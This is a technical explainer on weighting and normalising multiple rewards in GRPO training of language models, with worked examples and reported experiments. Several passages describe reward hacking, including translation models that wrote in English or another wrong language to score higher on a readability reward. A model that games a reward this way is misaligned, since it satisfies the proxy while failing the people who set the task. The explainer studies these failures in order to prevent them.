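# Combining several reward functions in GRPO training: how weights work, how they are chosen, and how imbalance leads to reward hacking

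## How GRPO turns several scores into one training signal

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method for language models. During training, the model writes several responses to the same prompt, and a scoring procedure grades each one. An update then makes responses that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. The model being trained is called the policy, and each score is called a reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, introduced the method and used it to improve a 7-billion-parameter model at mathematics.

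GRPO needs a single number for each response. Many teams want several qualities in a response, so they must combine several rewards into that number. They generally do this by simply adding the rewards, as Liu, Dong and colleagues observe in *GDPO* (2026).

Suppose a team is training a model to answer questions with short, known answers. The team wants each response to give the correct answer, put it on a last line that begins with "Answer:", and stay under 200 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Each requirement has its own reward, which is 1 if the response meets the requirement and 0 if it doesn't. Correctness is the main reward because the team cares about it most, while format and brevity are secondary rewards.

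### Where the scores come from

An answer checker is the simplest source of a score. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation page for a widely used open-source implementation, has sample code that extracts the final answer from a response, compares it with the reference answer and returns 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. A correct answer in a different notation would score 0. For programming tasks, the scoring procedure can use unit tests, which run the program and check its output.

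Format and length rules are also mechanical. Hugging Face's example format reward checks whether the response consists of a marked block of reasoning followed by a marked answer. Its example length reward returns the token count, so longer responses score higher. A brevity reward scores shorter responses higher or sets a limit, as in the 200-token rule above.

Some qualities have no such rule. For these, a team can train a reward model, a separate network that scores responses. It is trained on pairs of responses for which people chose the one they preferred, so that the difference between the two scores predicts the human choice. The team can also use another language model as a judge to grade the response directly.

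*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the weaknesses of each reward source. Rules are precise within their domain, but a policy can satisfy them through loopholes in the format, the length limit or the test cases. Shen and colleagues consider trained reward models the most open to exploitation, because they approximate human preferences from limited data and long training pushes the policy towards outputs unlike anything in that data. Judge models tend to reward wordiness and flattery, and their grades can change with the prompt.

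A single score also leaves out whatever it does not measure. The correctness checker in the example returns 1 for a right answer whether it is 150 tokens long or 5,000. Training therefore often combines rewards, and *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) lists common pairings: a correctness check with a score for format, length or style, or unit tests with a reward for fast code. The recipe for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* combines an accuracy reward with a format reward, both rule-based.

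The combined rewards can have different scales. When Liu and colleagues trained a model to call external tools, their format reward was 0 or 1 and their correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3.

### One training step

For a single prompt, a GRPO step runs as follows.

1. The current policy writes a group of G responses. DeepSeek's researchers used 64 per question; Hugging Face's recipe for DeepSeek-R1-Zero uses 16.
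2. Every reward function scores every response. Write rᵢₖ for the score of response i on reward k.
3. The trainer multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results, which gives the weighted sum Rᵢ = w₁rᵢ₁ + w₂rᵢ₂ + … + wₙrᵢₙ. The wₖ are the nominal weights, the ones a team writes in its configuration file.
4. The trainer computes the advantage of each response, Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation.
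5. The update raises the probability of every token in responses with a positive advantage and lowers it in responses with a negative one, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

GRPO compares each response's score with the group mean (step 4), whereas its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network to estimate the expected score. That network is typically about as large as the policy, so doing without it saves a good deal of memory and computation.

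Clipping and a KL penalty limit how far the policy moves. Clipping applies to the ratio of a token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that generated the group. It removes any incentive to push that ratio beyond a narrow band around 1. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) penalty lowers the objective as the policy drifts from a reference model, usually a copy of the policy from before training.

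Neither safeguard is always active. DeepSeek's researchers gave the KL penalty a coefficient of 0.04, while Hugging Face's trainer sets it to zero by default. The argument for zero is that a rule-based answer checker stays accurate however far the model drifts, whereas a learned reward model is accurate only near the responses it was trained on. That argument is weaker when a team adds a learned readability score to its checker. Clipping has no effect in Hugging Face's default setting, which performs one update per group.

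Suppose the team gives correctness a weight of 1 and each of the two secondary rewards a weight of 0.5, and the policy generates four responses to one question.

| Response | Correctness | Format | Brevity | Weighted sum | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: right, in format, long | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | +0.82 |
| B: right, out of format, short | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | +0.82 |
| C: wrong, in format, short | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0 |
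| D: wrong, out of format, long | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.63 |

The group mean is 1.0 and the standard deviation is 0.61. Response C is wrong, but its points for layout and length raise its total to the mean, so its advantage is zero and the update does not discourage it. If the team had set all three weights to 1, responses A, B and C would each have totalled 2 and had an advantage of +0.58. Training would then have reinforced the wrong answer as strongly as the two right ones. The conference summary of *GDPO* describes the same problem, in which an accurate but verbose response gets the same score as a brief but wrong one.

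If all responses in a group have the same weighted sum, the formula in step 4 becomes zero divided by zero. Shen and colleagues explain that implementations either add a small constant to the denominator or skip the group. Either way, the prompt contributes nothing to the reward-driven part of the update. Hugging Face's trainer logs the share of such groups.

Papers differ in which version of the standard deviation they use. The population version divides the sum of squared deviations by G, and the sample version divides it by G − 1. All worked examples here and below use the population version, as does the formula in Shen and colleagues' paper. Liu and colleagues report advantages of ±0.7071 for a group of two responses with different totals, which matches the sample version; the population version gives ±1. Switching from the population version to the sample version multiplies every advantage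 in a group by the same factor, about 0.87 for four responses and 0.99 for 64, so it never changes their order.

### Dr.GRPO: leaving out the standard deviation

The original GRPO objective contains two divisions that affect how much a response counts. It divides by the group's standard deviation when computing the advantage, and by each response's length when averaging over its tokens in the update. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) traces a bias to each division and proposes a variant with neither, called Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO Done Right". Its advantage is Rᵢ − group mean, which gives +0.5, +0.5, 0 and −1 for the four responses above.

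Dividing by the standard deviation biases GRPO toward very easy and very hard questions, whose rewards vary less because nearly all responses are right or nearly all are wrong. Suppose a policy answers one question correctly in four of eight responses and another in seven of eight. With a correctness reward of 1 or 0, the standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.33, so GRPO multiplies the deviations from the mean by 2 for the first question and by about 3 for the second.

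The length bias acts on individual responses. If a wrong response of 100 tokens and a wrong response of 1,000 tokens both have an advantage of −1, each token of the longer one receives a tenth of the penalty. Training therefore favours long responses among wrong answers and short ones among right answers. A team that adds a brevity reward to the original formula is adding it to an algorithm that already influences length in these two opposite ways.

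The supporting experiment trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on competition mathematics with both methods. Under GRPO, responses kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Dr.GRPO limited this growth, and its wrong responses on the test sets were substantially shorter. Because correctness was the only reward, the experiment is evidence about the two biases but not about how either method handles a mixture of rewards.

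Papers now use the name "Dr. GRPO" in different ways. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) uses it in the original sense, for removing both divisions, while Li and colleagues use it only for the change to the advantage. Hugging Face's trainer has a separate switch for each division. The division by the standard deviation matters most for how rewards combine.

Hugging Face warns that without dividing by the group's standard deviation, the size of the update depends on the raw scale of the rewards. If the team in the example doubled all three weights, GRPO's advantages would stay the same, but Dr.GRPO's would double. As a compromise, Hugging Face offers an option that subtracts the group's mean but divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, the set of prompts and responses that the trainer processes together.

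### Adding scores or adding advantages

So far the trainer has merged the rewards while they were still scores, and normalised the total afterwards. It can also work in the other order. It first computes an advantage for each reward on its own,

Aᵢₖ = (rᵢₖ − group mean of reward k) / group standard deviation of reward k,

and only then forms the sum w₁Aᵢ₁ + w₂Aᵢ₂ + … + wₙAᵢₙ. This is separate normalisation. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues proposed it for GRPO in *MO-GRPO* (2025), without weights. Liu and colleagues multiply each advantage by its weight, as in the formula here, and then normalise the result once more across the batch, so that the numbers do not grow as a team adds rewards.

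In the example, two responses score 1 on each reward and two score 0. Each reward therefore has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so every advantage on a single reward is +1 or −1. With weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.5, the weighted sum is 1 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 1 for response A, 1 for B, 0 for C and −2 for D. These sums are proportional to the advantages in the table.

The two orders of calculation happen to agree here because of the even splits. They would have given different proportions if three of the four responses had been short, or if correctness had run from −3 to 3. When a trainer adds the raw scores first, a reward whose scores vary more within the group has more influence on the total, even if the nominal weights are equal.

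### What counts as reward hacking

The weighted sum is a stand-in for what the team wants, and a policy can get better at the stand-in while it gets worse at the real task. This is reward hacking. Skalse, Howe and colleagues gave it a formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). They compare two reward functions: the true one, which captures what the designer is after, and the proxy, which training optimises. Let J(π) be the average reward that a policy π earns. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

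J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

In words, the proxy ranks the two policies one way and the true goal ranks them the other way.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose cleaning these rooms has true values of 1, 1.5 and 3, respectively, while the proxy gives 1 point for each. The proxy ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom (2 points) above cleaning only the kitchen (1 point), although the true values are 2.5 and 3. The proxy covers every room and rewards nothing undesirable, so only its weights are wrong. If the true values were 1, 1.5 and 2, the same proxy would be safe because it would never reverse the true order of any two sets of rooms.

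Skalse and colleagues prove that if every policy that acts with some randomness is allowed, as language models do, a pair of reward functions is unhackable under this definition only when one of them is constant and so ranks all policies equally. Nearly every usable proxy is therefore hackable in this sense, and a team cannot use the label to predict whether its own training run will go wrong. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a later definition that comes closer to addressing that question. It compares a policy with a base policy, such as ordinary human driving in a traffic simulation, and counts it as hacking if it optimises the proxy but earns less true reward than the base policy.

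Li and colleagues apply the 2022 definition to language models trained with several rewards, treating the combined reward as the proxy. The question-answering team can do the same. Suppose the team has lowered the weights for format and brevity to 0.4 each, so that a wrong answer receives at most 0.8 and a right one at least 1. One policy answers 60 per cent of questions correctly, but its answers are always long and badly formatted, so its average reward is 0.6. Another always gives a short, well-formatted wrong answer, and its average reward is 0.8. The second policy has the higher average reward even though it is never right, so secondary rewards can displace the main one even when the main one has the largest weight.

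## What a weight does after normalisation

A nominal weight multiplies a reward's scores, but the update uses advantages, which depend only on how each response's score differs from the others in its group. If a reward gives every response in the group the same score, it has no effect on the advantages, whatever its weight. A reward's effective weight, or its actual influence on the update, therefore also depends on the standard deviation of its scores within the group.

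### Deriving the effective weight

One measure of a reward's influence is its correlation with the advantage across the group. If the correlation is near 1, responses that score higher on the reward almost always get higher advantages. If it is near 0, the reward has little effect on which responses training reinforces.

The spread of reward k is sₖ, and the spread of the weighted sum R is s. Cov(k, j) is the covariance of rewards k and j, which is positive when responses that score high on one tend to score high on the other.

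1. The advantage is R minus the group mean, divided by s. Subtracting a constant and dividing by a positive number leave a correlation unchanged, so reward k has the same correlation with the advantage as with R.
2. R is a sum, so the covariance of reward k with R is also a sum. Reward k's own term is wₖsₖ², and every other reward j adds wⱼCov(k, j).
3. A correlation is a covariance divided by both spreads, which gives

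Corr(reward k, advantage) = (wₖsₖ² + Σⱼ wⱼCov(k, j)) / (sₖs), where the sum runs over all rewards j other than k.

If the rewards are uncorrelated with one another, the covariances vanish and the formula shrinks to wₖsₖ / s.

Ichihara and colleagues proved the unweighted version for an infinitely large group as Theorem 1 of their MO-GRPO paper. The weighted version follows from treating each weighted score as a separate reward. In a finite group, the formula holds with that group's own spreads and covariances, so the effective weights vary from group to group.

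Suppose the question-answering team now uses two rewards, correctness and a learned readability score between 0 and 1. The policy writes 20 responses to a question and 10 are right, so correctness has a spread of 0.5. The responses are about equally readable, so readability has a spread of only 0.05. Both weights are 1 and the two rewards are uncorrelated.

The spread of the total is √(0.5² + 0.05²) = 0.5025, so the advantage has a correlation of 0.5 / 0.5025 = 0.995 with correctness and 0.05 / 0.5025 = 0.0995 with readability. Being one spread above average adds about 1 to a response's advantage for correctness, but only about 0.1 for readability. To give the two rewards equal influence, the team would have to set the weight of readability to 10, which makes both correlations 0.707.

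Real rewards can differ this much. Ichihara and colleagues measured their machine translation rewards on a standard test set. For English to Japanese, the standard deviation of the readability score was 2.2 to 3.4 times that of the translation-quality score, depending on the model and the kind of text. For English to Chinese, which used a different readability score, the ratio was between 11 and 24 on literary text, social media posts and speech. These standard deviations are across many source sentences, so they are only a rough guide to the spread among responses to a single prompt.

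The imbalance is already present when the trainer adds the scores, before it divides by the group's standard deviation. Ichihara and colleagues show that the correlations are the same under Dr.GRPO, which omits the division. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) explain in *CorrGRPO* that this is because the whole group shares one divisor, which scales every advantage equally and leaves the rewards' relative weights unchanged.

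### How the balance shifts as the policy improves

The spread of a reward that is either 0 or 1 depends on how often responses earn it. If a share p of the group is correct, the spread is √(p(1 − p)), which peaks at 0.5 when half the group is correct and falls towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1. If 19 of the 20 responses are correct, the spread is 0.218. The ratio between the spreads of correctness and readability then falls from 10 to 4.4, even though the team has not changed the weights.

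The table gives each reward's correlation with the advantage as the policy improves, assuming readability keeps its spread of 0.05 and stays uncorrelated with correctness.

| Right answers out of 20 | Spread of correctness | Correctness / readability, both weights 1 | Correctness / readability, readability weight 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.995 / 0.10 | 0.71 / 0.71 |
| 16 | 0.4 | 0.99 / 0.12 | 0.62 / 0.78 |
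| 19 | 0.218 | 0.97 / 0.22 | 0.40 / 0.92 |
| 20 | 0 | none / 1 | none / 1 |

If a team chose the weight of 10 to balance the rewards when the policy gets half its answers right, readability would far outweigh correctness once the policy gets 95% right.

GRPO's bias toward very easy questions extends to secondary rewards, because all rewards share the same divisor. For a single correctness reward, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* gives the weight on a small improvement in the success rate p as 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is about 4.6 at 95 per cent and grows without limit towards 100 per cent. If correctness and readability both have a weight of 1, a response with readability 0.05 above the group's average gains 0.10 of advantage from it when 10 of 20 answers are right and 0.22 when 19 are.

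### What a weight is meant to express

*Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026) points out that whether a small effective weight is a mistake depends on what the team wants its weights to mean, and distinguishes three possible meanings.

The simplest reading treats the weights as exchange rates between raw scores. The goal is then to maximise the weighted sum of the average rewards, and GRPO's method of adding the scores before normalising them fits that goal. With both weights at 1, a gain of 0.05 in average readability is worth as much as five more correct answers in every hundred. Correctness dominates the advantages because the responses differ far more in correctness than in readability. This needs no fixing if the team intended that exchange rate, but the weights are wrong if the team set both to 1 to mean "equally important".

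The other two readings matter when rewards are correlated. In the readability example, suppose correct responses tend to be easier to read, with a correlation of 0.2 between the two rewards. By the full formula, the correlation of readability with the advantage rises from 0.10 to 0.29. If correct responses tend to be harder to read, with a correlation of −0.2 between the rewards, readability's correlation with the advantage falls to −0.10. Training then favours the less readable responses in the group on balance, even though readability has a positive weight.

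Hu and colleagues give an example with three rewards and four responses. Two of the rewards are near-duplicates, with a correlation of 0.98, and the third has a much larger scale. The third reward's variance is 91 per cent of the variance of the total. Applying the formula to their figures gives a correlation with the advantage of 0.98 for the large reward and 0.31 for each near-duplicate. If the three rewards were uncorrelated, the correlation with the advantage would be only 0.11 for each of the two small rewards.

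Olaleye and colleagues prefer to apply each weight to the part of its reward that does not overlap with the other rewards. Under this reading, a weight of 0.3 on length should not have a larger effect just because length correlates with accuracy. They mention but do not pursue the remaining option, which is to require the covariance between the combined advantage and each normalised reward to equal that reward's nominal weight. Under the exchange-rate reading, correlation between rewards needs no correction.

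### Only the ratios between weights matter

Multiplying all the reward weights by the same positive number doesn't change GRPO's advantages, so a weight of 0.5 is meaningful only relative to the other weights.

It also means that a team cannot strengthen one reward without weakening the rest. When the rewards are uncorrelated, the squares of their correlations with the advantage add up to 1, as 0.995² and 0.0995² do in the example. *Multi-GRPO* (2025) reports an image-generation experiment with rewards for the text in the picture, for colour, and from PickScore, a model trained to predict which images people prefer. The experiment kept the text and colour weights at 1 and raised the PickScore weight from 1 to 4, 7 and 10. As the weight rose, the PickScore reward improved and the other two fell.

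Changing a reward's units has the same effect as changing its weight. If the team's readability tool reports scores out of 100 instead of out of 1, readability gets a hundred times the influence relative to correctness under the same nominal weights. Ichihara and colleagues prove that such a change of units can reverse which of two responses GRPO prefers. For example, with both weights at 1, a right answer with a readability of 0.3 scores 1.3 in total, and a wrong one with a readability of 0.5 scores 0.5. On the 100-point scale, the right answer scores 31 and the wrong one 50. Any multiplier above 5 reverses the order. Weights published for one set of reward functions are therefore of little use for another unless the scales and spreads are similar.

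### A saturated reward drops out

When every response in a group earns the same score on a reward, that reward adds the same amount to every response's total. Subtracting the group mean removes that amount, so the reward has no effect on any advantage, however large its weight.

For a reward of 0 or 1, *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the probability that a group of N responses contains both successes and failures as 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ − pᴺ, where p is the probability that each response succeeds. For groups of eight, this is 99 per cent at a success rate of 50 per cent, but only 34 per cent at a success rate of 95 per cent.

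In small groups, the influence of correctness therefore varies sharply from group to group instead of declining gradually as in the table above. At a 95 per cent success rate, about two thirds of groups of eight contain no wrong answer, so readability alone determines every advantage. Another 28 per cent contain exactly one wrong answer, and correctness dominates because its spread is 0.33, or 6.6 times that of readability.

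With a single reward, a tied group contributes nothing to the update. Adding a second reward can bring the group back into training, which some researchers want. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) combines an accuracy reward with a diversity reward and writes out the variance of their weighted sum. If all answers are right or all are wrong, the accuracy term is zero, but the diversity term can keep the variance positive so that learning does not stall.

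When the eight answers tie because all are right, favouring the most readable one is harmless and probably what the team wants. But when all are wrong, the same calculation reinforces the most readable wrong answer.

### How normalisation erases a small weight

Many teams give a secondary reward a small weight to keep it secondary. Under GRPO, this fails in any group where only the secondary reward varies.

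Suppose the team goes back to rewarding correctness, with a weight of 1, and brevity, with a weight of 0.1. The policy writes eight responses to a hard question. None is correct and two are brief, so two responses have a total of 0.1 and the other six have 0. The mean is 0.025 and the standard deviation is 0.0433, so each brief response has an advantage of 0.075 / 0.0433 = 1.73. If the team cuts the brevity weight to 0.001, the totals, their mean and their standard deviation all shrink by a factor of 100, so the advantage is still 1.73.

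Li and colleagues give the general rule that if K of the n responses in a group share the higher of two totals and the rest share the lower one, each of the K responses gets an advantage of √((n − K)/K), which here is √(6/2) = 1.73. This advantage does not depend on the distance between the two totals. Under Dr.GRPO, the advantage of a brief response is its distance from the mean, so it shrinks as the weight does.

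The result changes if one of the six long responses is correct, because the group then has three different totals. The table compares the advantage of a brief, wrong response in the original group with its advantage in this one.

| Group of eight | Brevity weight | GRPO | Dr.GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None correct, two brief | 0.1 | +1.73 | +0.075 |
| None correct, two brief | 0.001 | +1.73 | +0.00075 |
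| One correct and long, two wrong and brief | 0.1 | −0.15 | −0.05 |
| One correct and long, two wrong and brief | 0.001 | −0.38 | −0.12 |

When a group contains a correct response, GRPO discourages the brief wrong answers, and the smaller weight makes the penalty stronger, as the team intended. If every response in the group is wrong, GRPO reinforces the brief ones at full strength.

Some implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation, but this substantially reduces the advantage only when the weight is extremely small. The trainer that Olaleye and colleagues used adds 0.0001 and uses the sample standard deviation. With those settings, the brief responses would get an advantage of 1.62 at a weight of 0.1 and 1.33 at a weight of 0.001. The advantage would not fall below 0.1 until the weight was around 0.00001.

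The same arithmetic can magnify a small difference between two rewards. Suppose correctness has a weight of 1 and brevity a weight of 0.99, and a group contains seven responses that are correct but long and one that is brief but wrong. The totals differ by only 0.01, yet the brief response gets an advantage of −2.65, the same as if brevity had almost no weight.

Learned scores cause a further problem because they rarely tie exactly. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) examines this for recommender models whose rewards come from a limited number of people's responses. If seven of eight rewards are equal and the eighth is higher by the smallest possible step, the eighth response gets an advantage of 2.47 when the sample standard deviation is used, the same as a complete success among seven failures. When such differences are no larger than the estimation error in the rewards,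 training reinforces whichever responses happened to score higher by chance. A readability model would have the same effect in a group where the correctness rewards are equal and the readability scores differ only by noise.

Reading weights as exchange rates also fails here, because GRPO divides each group's advantages by that group's standard deviation. Suppose that on one prompt four of eight responses are correct and all are long, while on a harder prompt none is correct and two are brief. With a brevity weight of 0.1, the squared advantages add up to 8 in both groups, so the two prompts affect the policy about equally. Under Dr.GRPO, which omits this division, they add up to 2 for the first prompt and 0.015 for the second, a ratio of 133 to 1. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* shows that dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch also preserves this ratio, since each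 group then contributes in proportion to its share of the reward variance.

The damage the erased weight can do depends on how often such groups occur. If the policy answers a question correctly 10 per cent of the time, 43 per cent of groups of eight contain no correct answer. If it answers correctly 5 per cent of the time, the share rises to 66 per cent. Training sets usually mix easy and hard prompts, and Li and colleagues conclude that under GRPO no single weight is safe for every prompt.

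## Normalising each reward before adding them

With separate normalisation, the trainer standardises each reward within the group, then adds the results. The spread of a reward's scores therefore no longer determines how much that reward counts. MO-GRPO and GDPO both work this way, but they differ in how they treat weights and in what they do after the addition.

### The calculation

MO-GRPO has no weights, so every reward counts equally, although Ichihara and colleagues mention weights as a natural extension. GDPO multiplies each standardised reward by a weight, adds the results, and normalises the sums again across the batch.

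The sums in each group already average zero, so the only effect of this batch step is to divide every advantage in the batch by the same number. When Liu and colleagues left the step out, some runs failed to converge. The worked examples below omit it because it does not change how responses compare with one another.

In the earlier readability example, correctness had a spread of 0.5 and readability had a spread of 0.05, so with both weights at 1, GRPO's advantage depended almost entirely on correctness. Normalising the rewards separately gives both a spread of 1, so each has a correlation of 0.71 with the advantage.

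Ichihara and colleagues prove the general result for K equally weighted rewards in a very large group:

Corr(reward i, advantage) = (1 + Zᵢ) / √(K + Y),

where Zᵢ is the sum of reward i's correlations with the other rewards, and Y is the sum of Zᵢ over all rewards. If the rewards are uncorrelated, every reward has a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage. This balance does not drift as the policy improves. With 19 of 20 answers right, both correlations are still 0.71, whereas under GRPO the readability weight of 10 that first balanced the two rewards had by then let readability dominate.

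Normalising each reward also makes its units irrelevant. Ichihara and colleagues prove that multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant to it never changes which of two responses MO-GRPO ranks higher. A team can therefore switch its readability tool from a 1-point to a 100-point scale without changing the weights.

Separate normalisation also keeps the effect of a small weight small in groups where only the secondary reward varies. In the earlier group of eight wrong answers, two of them brief, GRPO gave each brief response an advantage of 1.73 whether brevity had a weight of 0.1 or 0.001. With separate normalisation, the advantage is 0.173 for a weight of 0.1 and 0.00173 for a weight of 0.001. GDPO's batch step does not undo this, because it divides the advantages in all groups by the same number.

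The drawback is that the weights the team chooses no longer set a fixed exchange rate between the raw scores. Olaleye and colleagues show that GDPO in effect gives reward k a weight of wₖ/σₖ on each prompt, where σₖ is the reward's spread in that prompt's group. In the readability example, a right answer is worth 1/0.5 = 2 more than a wrong one, and a readability gain of 0.1 is worth 0.1/0.05 = 2. Training would therefore favour a wrong answer over a right one if its readability score were more than 0.1 higher. When 19 of 20 answers are right, the score would have to be more than 0.23 higher.

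### The argument that GRPO loses information

Liu and colleagues justify GDPO with an argument about information. They consider a group of two responses and two rewards that are each 0 or 1, so each response has a total of 0, 1 or 2. If the totals are 0 and 1, GRPO's advantages are −0.7071 and +0.7071. If the totals are 0 and 2, the advantages are exactly the same, although the better response now earns both rewards instead of one. GDPO gives ±0.7071 in the first case and ±1.4142 in the second. (These figures use the sample standard deviation.)

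In a group of two, both methods favour the same response but differ in how strongly this prompt counts compared with others in the batch. Dr.GRPO makes the same distinction, with advantages of ±0.5 and ±1. Liu and colleagues reply that Dr.GRPO's benefit fades as the number of responses or rewards grows. By their count, it can then produce only slightly more distinct sets of advantages than GRPO, while GDPO can produce many more. A higher count does not show that the extra distinctions are useful, so the case for GDPO depends on its experiments.

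One of their examples is also wrong for equal weights. They consider three responses that each have a total of 1, so that GRPO gives them all an advantage of zero. The first two responses earn one reward and the third earns the other: r₁ = (1, 1, 0) and r₂ = (0, 0, 1). According to the paper, GDPO would give non-zero advantages here. The calculation gives:

- r₁ standardised: +0.71, +0.71, −1.41
- r₂ standardised: −0.71, −0.71, +1.41
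- sum: 0, 0, 0

The two rewards cancel because r₂ = 1 − r₁. Whenever two 0-or-1 rewards have equal weights and all totals in the group are equal, either both rewards are constant across the group or one is always 1 minus the other, so normalising them separately also gives zero. Unequal weights prevent this cancellation, but they do so under GRPO too.

With three or more rewards, normalising each one separately can give different advantages to responses with equal totals. Suppose that, of four responses, the first earns only reward A, the second only B, and the third and fourth only C. GRPO gives all four an advantage of zero. With separate normalisation, the first two get +0.15 and the last two −0.15, because A and B are rarer in this group than C. Whether favouring rarer rewards is desirable depends on what they measure.

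### What MO-GRPO's experiments found

Ichihara and colleagues first tested MO-GRPO on a bandit problem, in which the policy repeatedly chooses one of 50 options. Each option had a hidden quality. Three rewards measured that quality with random noise, whose standard deviations were 10, 1 and 0.1. The second reward also subtracted a tenth of the first, so the two partly conflicted. The researchers used five random seeds and trained for 5,000 steps per run, with groups of eight.

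MO-GRPO improved on all three rewards and found a good policy fastest. GRPO and Dr.GRPO improved slowly or not at all on the two less noisy rewards. The expected value of every reward rose with the option's quality, so the same option was best for all three. The experiment therefore does not test a trade-off between competing goals, but it does show that GRPO mainly optimises the noisiest reward.

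In the translation experiments, three models of about 3 billion parameters learned to translate English into easily readable Japanese, and two of them also learned to translate into Chinese. The two rewards were BLEURT, a learned score for how well a translation matches a reference, and a readability score. GPT-4o-mini then compared each trained model's translations with those of its base model for accuracy and readability. This comparison is a held-out measure because GPT-4o-mini played no part in training.

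For the Llama model translating into Japanese, GRPO raised readability from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered BLEURT from 0.65 to 0.60. The judge preferred its translations to the base model's in only 35.6 per cent of comparisons. MO-GRPO raised both scores slightly, to 0.69 and 0.66, and the judge preferred its translations to the base model's in 68.8 per cent of comparisons. The table gives the win rates for all five combinations. Dr.GRPO here removes only the division by the standard deviation.

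| Target language and model | GRPO | Dr.GRPO | MO-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese, Sarashina | 66.0% | 68.4% | 76.8% |
| Japanese, Qwen | 53.0% | 69.6% | 88.8% |
| Japanese, Llama | 35.6% | 42.6% | 68.8% |
| Chinese, Qwen | 53.9% | 62.4% | 68.1% |
| Chinese, Llama | 33.2% | 28.3% | 71.7% |

Llama's win rates were low because the readability score penalised difficult Japanese words, and the GRPO-trained model learned to avoid them by writing in English. One such output scored 0.99 for readability. In the Chinese task, 68.7 per cent of the GRPO model's outputs were not in Chinese, compared with 14.7 per cent for the base model and 5.6 per cent for MO-GRPO.

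Two further tests suggest that other fixes work nearly as well as MO-GRPO. When the researchers added a large penalty for text in the wrong language, GRPO's share of non-Chinese output fell to 1.2 per cent and its win rate rose to 71.5 per cent, close to MO-GRPO's 74.0 per cent. Standardising each reward with a fixed mean and standard deviation, measured in advance on older translation data, also prevented the hacking, although MO-GRPO did slightly better. Ichihara and colleagues conclude that a reasonable scale for each reward matters more than recalculating it for every group. A fixed scale must be measured before training, however, and can be wrong when the statistics differ between types of text.

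Giving rewards equal influence can also leave their scores almost unchanged. In an instruction-following task, a learned quality score favoured long responses, while a length reward favoured responses close to a reference length. GRPO raised the Llama model's quality score from 5.26 to 5.56, but the length reward fell from 0.42 to 0.37. MO-GRPO ended at 5.28 and 0.42, almost the same as the base model. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the right outcome when both rewards matter equally. A team that cared mainly about quality would not, and it could not give quality more influence with unweighted MO-GRPO.

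A single judge model determined the win rates, without human evaluation. Some are hard to explain from the rewards alone. For example, MO-GRPO's win rate for Qwen was 88.8 per cent, although readability rose by only 0.01 and BLEURT did not change. MO-GRPO did not always prevent reward hacking in later tests, which are described in the section on exploiting the easier reward.

### GDPO compared with GRPO

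Liu and colleagues compared GDPO with GRPO on tool calling, mathematics and programming.

For tool calling, they trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters for 100 steps, sampling four responses per prompt and using the format and correctness rewards described earlier. They repeated each run five times and tested the models on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a tool-use benchmark.

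| Model and method | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| 1.5B, GRPO without the standard deviation | 29.26% | 0% |
| 1.5B, GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |
| 3B, GRPO | 39.20% | 81.64% |
| 3B, GDPO | 40.87% | 82.23% |

The variant without the standard deviation reached about the same correctness reward in training as GDPO, but it never learned the format. Liu and colleagues attribute this to instability. Another possible explanation is the difference in reward scales, since correctness ran from −3 to 3 and format from 0 to 1. If two of four responses score 3 for correctness and the other two score −3, their squared deviations from the mean add up to 36. If the four differ only in format, with two scoring 1 and two scoring 0, the sum is 1. Without division by the standard deviation, prompts of the second kind have very little influence on the update.

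The difference in scale also complicates the comparison between GRPO and GDPO. Normalising each reward separately cancels the correctness reward's larger range, so GDPO changes the balance between the rewards as well as the number of distinct advantages. A GRPO run with the correctness reward rescaled to a range of 1 would have separated the two effects.

The mathematics experiments used two rewards, each either 0 or 1, one for the right answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. Liu and colleagues trained three models for 500 steps, using groups of 16 responses. The table shows accuracy in per cent on five benchmarks, with GRPO first and GDPO second.

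| Benchmark | DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-7B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 83.6 / 86.2 | 94.1 / 93.9 | 93.9 / 93.9 |
| AIME | 23.1 / 29.4 | 50.2 / 53.1 | 54.6 / 56.9 |
| AMC | 64.5 / 69.0 | 83.8 / 84.0 | 85.2 / 84.3 |
| Minerva | 43.5 / 44.0 | 53.2 / 53.8 | 52.4 / 51.9 |
| Olympiad Bench | 44.3 / 46.6 | 60.2 / 59.7 | 66.8 / 67.5 |

GDPO is ahead in ten of the 15 comparisons, GRPO is ahead in four, and one is a tie. Half of GDPO's wins are on the smallest model. GDPO also had fewer responses over the length limit in all 15 comparisons, although both methods reduced the share of such responses to a few per cent in almost every case.

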